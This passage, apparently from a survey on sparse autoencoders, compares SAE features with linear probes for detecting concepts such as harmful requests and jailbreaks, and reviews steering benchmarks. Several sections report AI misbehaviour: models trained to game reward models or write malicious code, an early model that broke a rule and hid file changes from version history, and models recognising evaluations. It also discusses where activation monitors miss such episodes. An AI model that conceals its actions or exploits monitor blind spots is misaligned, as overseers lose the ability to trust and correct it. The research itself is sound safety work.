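A feature can also drop out because other features outrank it. In a TopK SAE, a small change in wording can push a feature out of the top k even if the meaning stays the same. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this with a quantity they call sensitivity:

sensitivity of a feature = probability that it is active on a paraphrase, given that it was active on the original

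In TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, rare features, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, became less sensitive as k rose. Their average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128, and varying the SAE width across three values made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, so someone who chose among these SAEs by reconstruction would have picked the ones with the least sensitive rare features.

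Raising k, the number of features kept active, admits more features but also moves the cutoff further down the ranking, where scores are closer together. The lowest-ranked active feature and the highest-ranked inactive one had nearly equal scores on about 10% of examples at k = 32 and 54% at k = 128. In one case, a feature held the last of 128 places by a margin of 0.022, then fell to 155th on a paraphrase with the same content. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% were no longer active on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

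Some of the decline may come from what counts as active. Suppose a feature scores strongly on ten texts and weakly on ten others. If a small budget makes it active only on the strong texts, and it stays active on all their paraphrases, its sensitivity is 1. A larger budget makes it active on the weak texts too. If it stays active on half of their paraphrases, its sensitivity drops to 0.75, even though it now catches 15 paraphrases instead of 10. A threshold well above zero would exclude many of the weak cases. Catching more weak cases may partly explain why Kantamneni and colleagues got better detectors from SAEs with more active features, although they used a different model and activation rule and combined many features.

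Huang and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding a training penalty that applies when a feature active on the original fails to outrank its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, the penalty raised the average sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss in reconstruction. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma 2 9B. Rare features in GPT-2 still missed more than 40% of the paraphrases, though some of these features may represent particular words, in which case they should not activate when those words change.

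### Features against probes on 113 datasets

A fair test of SAE features as detectors has to include linear probes, which also detect concepts in a model's activations but don't need a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a tweet is happy, and whether a headline appeared on the front page. They tested Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

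For each task, they trained standard classifiers on the activations at the last token, and SAE probes on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They then imagined someone who tries every available method, picks the one that scores best on validation data, and uses it on the test data. If SAE probes are useful, this person should do better when they are among the options.

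With plenty of balanced training data, the SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this, and hoped that features would help more under difficult conditions:

- They reduced the training set to as few as two examples.
- They changed the share of positive examples, from 5% to 95%.
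- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- On eight tasks, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of these conditions. On the changed test texts, they often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

Bricken and others had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once they could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising SAE results had misled the researchers several times until they found a strong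 enough baseline.

One result did favour features. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a single feature often disagreed with the labels, and many of those labels looked wrong. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On sentences with contradicted labels, the feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. An SAE learns its features without labels, so wrong labels can't distort them. However, logistic regression could also identify the mislabelled sentences, so an SAE wasn't needed to find the problem.

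Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that current SAEs have serious shortcomings, but they present the study as one data point rather than a verdict on the whole approach. They add that even a perfect dictionary might give a probe only a small advantage.

### Detecting harmful requests

The DeepMind team looked more closely at one safety task, recognising when a user wants help to do harm. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make the task hard, they included some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusal. They also included some harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a question about how many words a dangerous instruction has. A detector that only looked for alarming words would get these wrong.

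Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that had not appeared in training. If features correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should ignore accidental patterns in the training data. The researchers therefore expected such a probe to cope better with new jailbreaks, but it coped worse.

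| Detector | Familiar kinds of text | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | AUC of 1.0 | AUC of about 0.999 |
| Single SAE feature | failed to fit even the training examples | below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | nearly perfect | clearly worse than the linear probe |

Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. On familiar text, a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on the new text it scored 0.048 lower. Some of the information that generalises to new jailbreaks therefore seems to be in the reconstruction error.

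Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may not have learned the right ones. The features for accidental patterns may also be as good as the features for real ones, in which case there is no reason to expect a small number of features to generalise better.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to SAEs, because the team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental patterns, such as the question marks, that the linear probe might otherwise have learned. The team thinks it could have found these patterns in other ways with more time.

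These findings and other negative results led the team to give basic SAE research a lower priority in 2025. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour but no longer expected them to transform interpretability. For monitoring, they recommended linear probes, which take little compute and worked better than they had expected.

A linear probe needs labelled examples. Harmful requests are easy to write, but cases in which a model is known to be planning a deception are much harder to collect. Neither study tested a concept with such hard-to-collect examples, and a feature found without labels might have an advantage for these concepts.

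### When the event is rare

As with alarms based on neuron descriptions, even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms if the event is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful events and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts, and that one text in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million texts,

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 9,999

share of alarms that are true = 95 / 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

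For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only 95 false ones, or about one in 10,500 harmless texts. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a researcher would have to test about 31,600 harmless texts without a false alarm. The DeepMind test set had 3,850 examples in total.

Two detectors can both have an AUC of 0.999 but very different rates of false alarms. One might score one harmless text in 1,000 above every harmful text and rank all the others correctly. If one text in 10,000 is harmful and the threshold is set to catch 95% of harmful texts, only about 9% of this detector's alarms are correct. The other might score one harmful text in 1,000 below every harmless text and make no other mistakes. It can catch 95% of harmful texts without any false alarms.

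A detector with many false alarms can still be worth running if a second, slower check follows. If the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, the original 10,094 alarms fall to about 86 true and 100 false. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and some texts, such as a harmless crime novel, might trigger false alarms in both.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

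*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these comparisons tested SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In a detection task, someone has already chosen the concept, and there are many good ways to find it. An SAE is more useful when no one knows which concept to look for, because it provides a long list of concepts to choose from.

Their main example comes from Movva and others, who wanted to know which properties of a headline attract readers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and turned their labels into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, word sequences or prompting a language model directly. Human raters also found them more helpful.

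One group similarly compared two versions of OLMo 2 by looking for features that separated their outputs, and found that the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Researchers have also used SAE features to study a dataset of human preferences for training chatbots. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability.

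Peng and colleagues explain why unreliable features do less damage when researchers use them to find hypotheses. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that surprising headlines attract readers, the researcher can label all the headlines for surprise and check whether the surprising ones do attract more readers. It doesn't matter much that the feature missed some of them, because the researcher needed it only to come up with the hypothesis.

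This check can identify false leads, but not concepts missing from the list. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, or the feature is mislabeled, no one will think to test that concept. A social scientist with ten good hypotheses may not mind missing another, but a safety auditor might if the missing hypothesis is that the model deceives its users.

Most of this evidence also concerns texts, not a model's internal state. The headline study used an SAE to describe headlines, and the OLMo comparison described what the models wrote. Smith and colleagues similarly observed that, in their own work, SAEs had helped at least as much with understanding the dataset as with understanding the model.

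Auditing a model with a planted hidden goal would be a more direct test, because the auditors don't know the goal and their answer can be checked against it. Smith and colleagues listed audits among the few promising uses of SAEs. Some newer evidence from models trained to misbehave comes from a method that doesn't use a dictionary.

### Readings in words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It translates activations into words the model is inclined to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed how much a small change in the residual stream h changes the final residual stream at the same or a later position, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

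J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Passing J_ℓh_ℓ through the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix then gave a score for every token. The directions need no manual labels because each one already corresponds to a token.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" had the top score at several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared at later layers. Neither the citrus fruits nor the arithmetic showed in the model's output.

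They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They asked it to think of a member of some category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped part of the representation of its choice for the same part of another's. The new choice was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the part that the J-lens can express, which they call the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped the rest.

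Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to two models that had learned to misbehave in training. One tried to please biased reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and its readouts included "reward" and "bias". The other was disposed to write malicious code, and its readouts included "secretly" and "trick". These words are good leads, but two models are too few to estimate how often the method would find an unknown goal. An auditor would also need to know how often "trick" appears in the readouts of models that haven't learned to misbehave.

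A word in the readout doesn't show what the model intends. A concept appeared most often when the researchers told models to think about it, less often when they told models to ignore it, and least often when they gave no instruction.

The absence of a word from a J-lens readout is weak evidence too. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The J-lens covers only concepts that are single tokens, and its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the model. According to Anthropic's post about the work, speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar don't depend on the J-space. An unwanted behavior that is just as automatic might not show up there either.

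Other methods describe activations in whole sentences. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, one copy of a language model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The Machine Herald (2026), a site whose articles are written by a language model, reports that the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance in three Claude models. A description with the right subject but a false detail could still allow a fairly accurate reconstruction.

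*Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (Robo Rhythms, 2026) reports that NLA descriptions indicated evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method doesn't indicate evaluation awareness indiscriminately. But most real conversations are very different from benchmark problems. Coding requests from real users would be a better comparison, since they would show whether the descriptions reflect recognition of a test or just a certain kind of programming task.

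### Features in system cards

A system card is a company's published report on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles among several "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Two months later, the card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section on large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards the model for good results.

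*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features have labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion page, *Section 4b*, explains that an automated pipeline flagged training transcripts using features for concepts such as reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Anthropic used much the same procedure for Claude Opus 4.7.

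The team chose these concepts in advance, so this is the kind of task on which linear probes did better in both comparisons. SAEs may still be convenient, because one dictionary covers many concepts without a separate probe for each. If people read the flagged transcripts, they can tolerate many false alarms. Missed cases are a bigger problem, because no one reads the unflagged transcripts.

Anthropic also uses features to interpret behaviour it has already found. In a few tests, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then tried to hide it, in one case by keeping file changes out of the project's version history. In the newsletter *Agentic AI*, Huang quotes the system card's finding that features associated with "concealment, strategic manipulation, and avoiding suspicion" were active alongside the relevant reasoning.

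This is evidence that the model represented its actions as concealment and wasn't just making an odd mistake. The evidence is weaker if the same features are often active in innocent transcripts, such as a security review or a conversation about a spy novel.

This is much weaker evidence that the features alone could have found these episodes. According to Huang, the episodes made up fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At that rate, a detector that caught 95% of episodes and wrongly flagged 1% of other interactions would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each episode it caught.

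## Steering a model with features

Steering with a feature, unlike detection, works only if later layers respond to the change in activations, and it is useful only if it does not degrade the rest of the output.

### Adding and clamping

To steer with an SAE feature, a researcher chooses a feature, a layer and the token positions to act on, then changes the activations there while the model writes. Let x be an activation, d the feature's direction and f(x) the feature's value. Adding pushes every activation by the same amount:

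x′ = x + αd

Clamping replaces the feature's value, as in the colour example, and aims to make it the same number c everywhere:

x′ = x + (c − f(x))d

Suppose d = (0.6, 0.8) and f(x) = ReLU(d · x − 0.6). At a token where x = (3, 1), the feature's value is 2. Clamping it to 5 adds 3d, which gives (4.8, 3.4), and adding αd with α = 3 does the same. At a token where x = (−1, 0.5), the feature is inactive. Adding αd with α = 3 gives (0.8, 2.9) and a feature value of 2.2. Clamping adds 5d, which gives (2, 4.5). The feature's value is then 4.2 instead of 5, because d · x − 0.6 was −0.8 before the change and ReLU had turned it into zero.

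Clamping can also weaken a feature it is meant to strengthen. If c is 3, clamping lowers the feature's value wherever it is already above 3. To avoid this, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds the feature's direction instead.

The layer matters because steering affects only what the model computes afterwards. Changing a word's activations comes too late if attention has already moved the relevant information elsewhere, as it does with first letters in Gemma 2 2B.

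### Sweeping the strength

The best strength varies from feature to feature, so researchers try a range and measure both the intended effect and the damage. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, had a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it addresses the instruction and whether it is fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

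combined score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the combined score zero, while the ordinary mean of 2, 2 and 0 would be 1.33. A sweep for one instruction might look like this:

| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

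Strengths 2 and 4 get the same combined score, but the concept barely appears at strength 2, and the answer only partly addresses the question at strength 4, so the separate ratings are worth reporting too. The researcher also needs to choose the strength on one set of instructions and test it on another, as with a detector's threshold.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of steering Gemma 2 9B. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but then warned against excessive drinking, and the response scored 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero.

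The effect of a given steering strength depends on the size of the activations. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average length of about 1,577 for the activations they steered in Qwen3-1.7B, but only 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a steering vector of length 10 is therefore a substantial change in Llama but a negligible one in Qwen. The strength needed can also change with depth. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that, in a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 needed more than the highest strength tried, compared with 46% at layer 36.

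Automatic checks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that common detectors, which look for loops and unusual lengths, flagged no degeneration in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

Average effects can also hide prompts where steering backfires. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies vectors built from contrasting examples, not SAE features, and reports that they push behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. The problem was worst along directions where a tiny change to the vector has a large effect on the output. Steering along only those directions reversed the intended behaviour 53% to 100% of the time, depending on the condition.

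### Why a detector may not steer

Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is 1 if a concept is present and 0 if not, and n is an unrelated quantity that varies between texts. Subtracting the second number from the first gives s, so the direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. But the concept moves the activation only along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to steer the model also lowers the second number, which later layers may use for something else.

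An SAE detects a feature with its encoder weights and writes it back with separate decoder weights. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the encoder weights may not represent the feature cleanly, which is why steering uses the decoder direction. Even that direction may have little influence on the output, because SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, regardless of how later layers use them.

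*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares steering with a feature that is active on a particular word and steering with one that promotes a particular word. The first feature, at layer 8, was active on "primary". Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". The second feature, at layer 22, had a direction that promotes "hair". At a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a fairly coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

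They measured the two roles in 2,600 features from Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 from Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they multiplied its direction by the model's final matrix to find the 20 tokens it most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the resulting probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

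Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third mostly had high output scores and input scores near zero, and few features scored high on both. Early features may still be useful for some kinds of steering, since the output score is based only on the next token and can't detect a gradual change in the style or argument of a long answer.

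### AxBench

AxBench tests whether each method can make a model include a given concept in an answer that still follows the instruction. Wu and colleagues tested two layers in each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from automatic labels of public SAE features at those layers, so every concept had a matching feature.

Wu and colleagues gave the methods that need training data 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. The steered model answered ten instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to compute the final score.

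The main baselines were:

- Prompting, where another language model writes an instruction to include the concept.
- Fine-tuning, either of all the model's weights or with LoRA and LoReFT, which train a small number of additional parameters.
- Difference of means, which adds the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.
- ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which trains a single direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it.

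They also used AUC to measure how well most of the methods detect the same concepts. The scores below are averages over the four layers, except that full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
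| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE features. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Difference of means had a modest advantage over SAEs, doing better on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half.

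The SAE scores above come from adding the feature's direction. Clamping the feature's value instead lowered the average score to 0.088. The reversals described earlier don't explain the drop, because a version of clamping that could only raise the value scored 0.090.

The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage to the other methods when a feature's automatic label is wrong. Difference of means still learns the labelled concept from examples, but the SAE method has to steer with a feature that represents something else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the result. For the smaller model, they also used SAEs trained on its base version instead of the chat version they steered.

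AxBench tests whether a method can add a topic to an answer. It doesn't test whether steering can remove a behaviour, or whether it still works when a user tries to override the prompt. These abilities are among the main reasons to want an alternative to prompting.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs did badly in AxBench partly because Wu and colleagues had chosen the features without checking their effect on the output. In their tests, they counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in the steered text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this count from about 0.5–0.6 per text to 1.1–1.4. The test is partly circular, because it uses a feature's token list both to select the feature and to score it.

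Their second test avoids that problem by using AxBench's concepts and a language model as the judge. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 scored 0.546, compared with 0.191 in the original study. At layer 31 they scored 0.470, compared with 0.140. ReFT-r1 originally scored 0.630 and 0.401, so the selected features did worse than ReFT-r1 at layer 20 and better at layer 31. Prompting scored much higher than both, at 1.075 and 1.072.

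This comparison is unequal because Arad and colleagues copied the baseline scores from AxBench but used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini) and different instructions. Even without selection, their SAE features scored 0.293 and 0.387. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than selecting features by output score.

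One likely contributor is the order of the calculations. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over the answers, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over the answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction without the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. In AxBench both answers score zero, and so does their average. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a combined score of 1.2, although neither answer did what the task required.

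The selection also drops concepts from the SAE average but not from the baselines' averages. If a method averages 0.5 on 40 of 100 concepts and has no usable feature for the other 60, its average over all 100 is 0.2, counting the missing concepts as zero. The features that fail the test matter as much as those that pass to someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept.

The improvement at layer 20 is better evidence for selection, since most of it appeared only with the filter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also supports choosing features by more than how closely their activity tracks a behaviour. It reports that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy for steering. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe steered about equally well, so when a concept is split among several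 features, ranking by score may leave out useful ones.

### Choosing better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for the tag that best matched its activity. They ignored tags with few posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

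On several forums, the selected features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench. The paper's title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but its conclusion is more cautious. The features still did worse than prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long automatic description of several kinds of text. LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

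| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | automatic labels of SAE features | the same, minus those whose feature has little effect | forum tags that match a feature well |
| Intervention | add the direction | raise the feature's value and use the SAE's reconstruction | clamp the feature and keep the reconstruction error |
| Instructions per concept | 5 to choose the strength, 5 to test | 5 and 5, from a different mix | 20, in repeated splits |
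| Strength chosen by | the judge's combined score | concept words balanced against fluency | the judge's combined score |
| Baselines | tested on the same concepts | copied from AxBench | prompting tested again, LoRA copied |

Wu and colleagues state that they chose the steering strength separately for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen nevertheless say that AxBench used a single strength for all features, and they present choosing one for each feature as an improvement. The difference in tuning is that Jørgensen and Hansen tried more strengths on more instructions.

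Two of their checks make the improvement more credible. When they steered 100 random features with the old automatic labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the new procedure alone doesn't explain the gain. They also tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, then included another layer and four other forums in the final test. Surprisingly, removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that much of the gain came from clearer labels, at least for common topics.

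The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does than for deployed products.

### Labels that fit only some strengths

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether labels still fit at other strengths. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had a label about disclaimers in which a model says it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Steering the feature at a strength of 1,000 eliminated the disclaimers rather than producing more. At 500, the model instead began to write like a contemplative philosopher.

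They conclude that the feature's label holds only over a range of activation values and doesn't describe what the direction causes in general. Steering can push the feature far beyond the strongest activations that ordinary text produces.

Only a minority of the Qwen answers at a strength of 500 were fully coherent, which weakens that example. Suppressing a feature in Gemma 2 2B with a strength of −200 gave a cleaner one, replacing the disclaimers with a collective "we" voice while the text remained coherent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no further coherent switches when they screened 50 Qwen features, but the text had already degraded at the strengths where a switch would appear, so the screen doesn't show how common such switches are.

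They also found that suppressing several features together can do harm even when suppressing each one alone does not. Qwen could still write recipes and explain how to change a tyre after losing any one of three features, which represented philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. With all three suppressed, it wrote sentences with placeholders where the content should have been.

To check whether the size of the change was responsible, they pushed the activations equally far in random directions. Placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random pushes. The random pushes did a different kind of damage, reducing the variety of words by a third. A safety test that suppresses features one at a time could miss the effect of suppressing all three together.

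### Predicting side effects

Testing every feature at every strength takes a lot of compute, so Duan tried to predict which features would steer cleanly from measurements made before any steering. The measurements included how closely a feature's direction resembles others in the dictionary, how often it is active alongside other features, and how strongly it directly affects the logits.

He then steered 300 features in each of four models and measured two outcomes, stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistent the direction of the change in the logits is across texts, where 1 means the change always lies along one line. Collateral spread is the number of features at a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

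To test the predictions, Duan ranked features that he had left out of the fitting and steered the best and worst on new texts:

| Model | Stability: predicted clean / messy | Collateral: predicted clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

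Only GPT-2 small showed a significant improvement on both measures. In Llama, the selected features had about a quarter less collateral spread, but their effects still varied greatly from text to text (stability 0.220). The best single predictor also differed between models, so a researcher would have to steer a sample of features in each new model before predicting the rest.

Duan's main tests used a steering strength of 1, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen went up to 400 in Gemma 2 2B. Side effects could therefore be quite different at the strengths people use to change a whole answer. In GPT-2 small, doubling the strength already weakened the advantage in collateral spread. Duan also measured this spread with another SAE, which can't show changes in anything missing from its dictionary.

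### Steering along a curve

Adding a direction moves activations in a straight line, which causes trouble when the values of a concept lie on a curve. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within about 0.22 of the centre, where the activation doesn't resemble any day. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. A dictionary that splits the circle among several features makes that path harder to follow, because no single feature's direction follows the curve.

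*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tests steering on a model that predicts numbers drawn from distributions with a standard deviation of 100 and a mean between 300 and 700. Moving the activations in a straight line from one mean towards another pushed the predictions far from any distribution of that kind. Moving them along a smooth curve fitted to the activations kept the predictions much closer to the target.

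Wurgaft and colleagues measured how natural the outputs remain along such a path, according to *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which uses the same measure:

E = ∫₀¹ distance(γ(t), M) dt

Here γ(t) is the model's output a fraction t of the way along the path, and M is a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs. A low E means the outputs along the path stay close to normal ones. Steering that has no effect also gets a low E, so the measure needs to be used with a test of whether the output reaches the intended value.

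Steering along a straight line is sometimes adequate. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that its curved method helps most where the activations lie on strongly curved shapes. Steering along a curve also requires finding the curve first, either from examples with known values or from unlabelled activations. This is easiest for concepts with a natural order, such as dates and quantities. It is much less clear what the curve would be for honesty or harmful intent.

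### Removing features from a classifier

Editing by features worked well in an experiment that Marks and colleagues reported alongside their work on feature circuits. They trained a classifier on Pythia 70M's activations to distinguish professors' biographies from nurses'. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly only about 62% of the time.

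The method, SHIFT, starts by finding the features that most affect the classifier's decision. A person then reads the texts that activate each one, marks the features that have nothing to do with the task, and ablates them. Here the irrelevant features were for gender, such as ones active on pronouns and names. Ablating them raised the accuracy to about 88%. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations, still with the biased data, raised it to about 93%, roughly the same as training on balanced data.

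Several conditions made it possible to remove the classifier's reliance on gender. The researchers knew what the classifier was supposed to detect, and gender has obvious signs in text, so a person could recognise the features to remove. The dictionary also had features for most of the gender information the classifier relied on. If much of that information had been in the reconstruction error, the classifier could have kept using it after the edit. The classifier also only chose between two professions, so the edit could not make generated text less fluent.

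SHIFT is most useful when there are no examples in which the wanted and unwanted signals point to different labels. If such examples exist, one can train the classifier on them instead, which worked just as well here.

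## Measuring the distance to reliable reading and steering

Marks and colleagues could confirm that SHIFT worked because they had balanced data for testing the edited classifier. People who use features to monitor or steer a deployed model rarely have such data for the cases that matter most, so they have to judge from other tests how the method will behave.

### What reliability requires

Suppose a developer wants to stop a coding assistant from hiding changes to a user's files. A feature for concealment serves as the detector. When its value passes a threshold, the software steers the assistant away from concealment. This could go wrong in several ways, and each one leads to a requirement:

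- The feature has to work on whatever users send, including languages and file formats that were missing from the tests.
- The developer's account of the feature has to predict the results of interventions nobody has tried, because no one can test every steering strength on every prompt.
- Steering has to leave other behaviour alone, within a stated limit. An assistant that stopped hiding file changes but also stopped keeping passwords private would be no improvement.
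- The developer has to know how often the detector fails on rare events, since concealment is rare.
- All of this has to remain true after further training, which can change the directions that the dictionary found.

Failures at each stage add up. If the dictionary covers 90% of the relevant cases, the detector catches 95% of those, and steering succeeds in 90% of the cases caught, the whole system works in 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%, of relevant cases.

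### Two goals and two yardsticks

Researchers disagree about whether reliability requires a full account of the model. Two opposing statements appeared within days of each other around the start of December 2025.

Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which reveals many wrong assumptions at once, while testing a model from outside yields only a few clues per experiment. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

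Gao suggests two measures of progress. For features, researchers would write an explanation of when each one is active, simulate its values from the explanation, put the simulated values into the model, and check whether the model gets worse. Tigges and colleagues ran a test of this kind on single neurons. For circuits, he suggests causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with its value on another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small carry only the repeated name and its position, their output from any other sentence with the same name repeated in the same position should work equally well.

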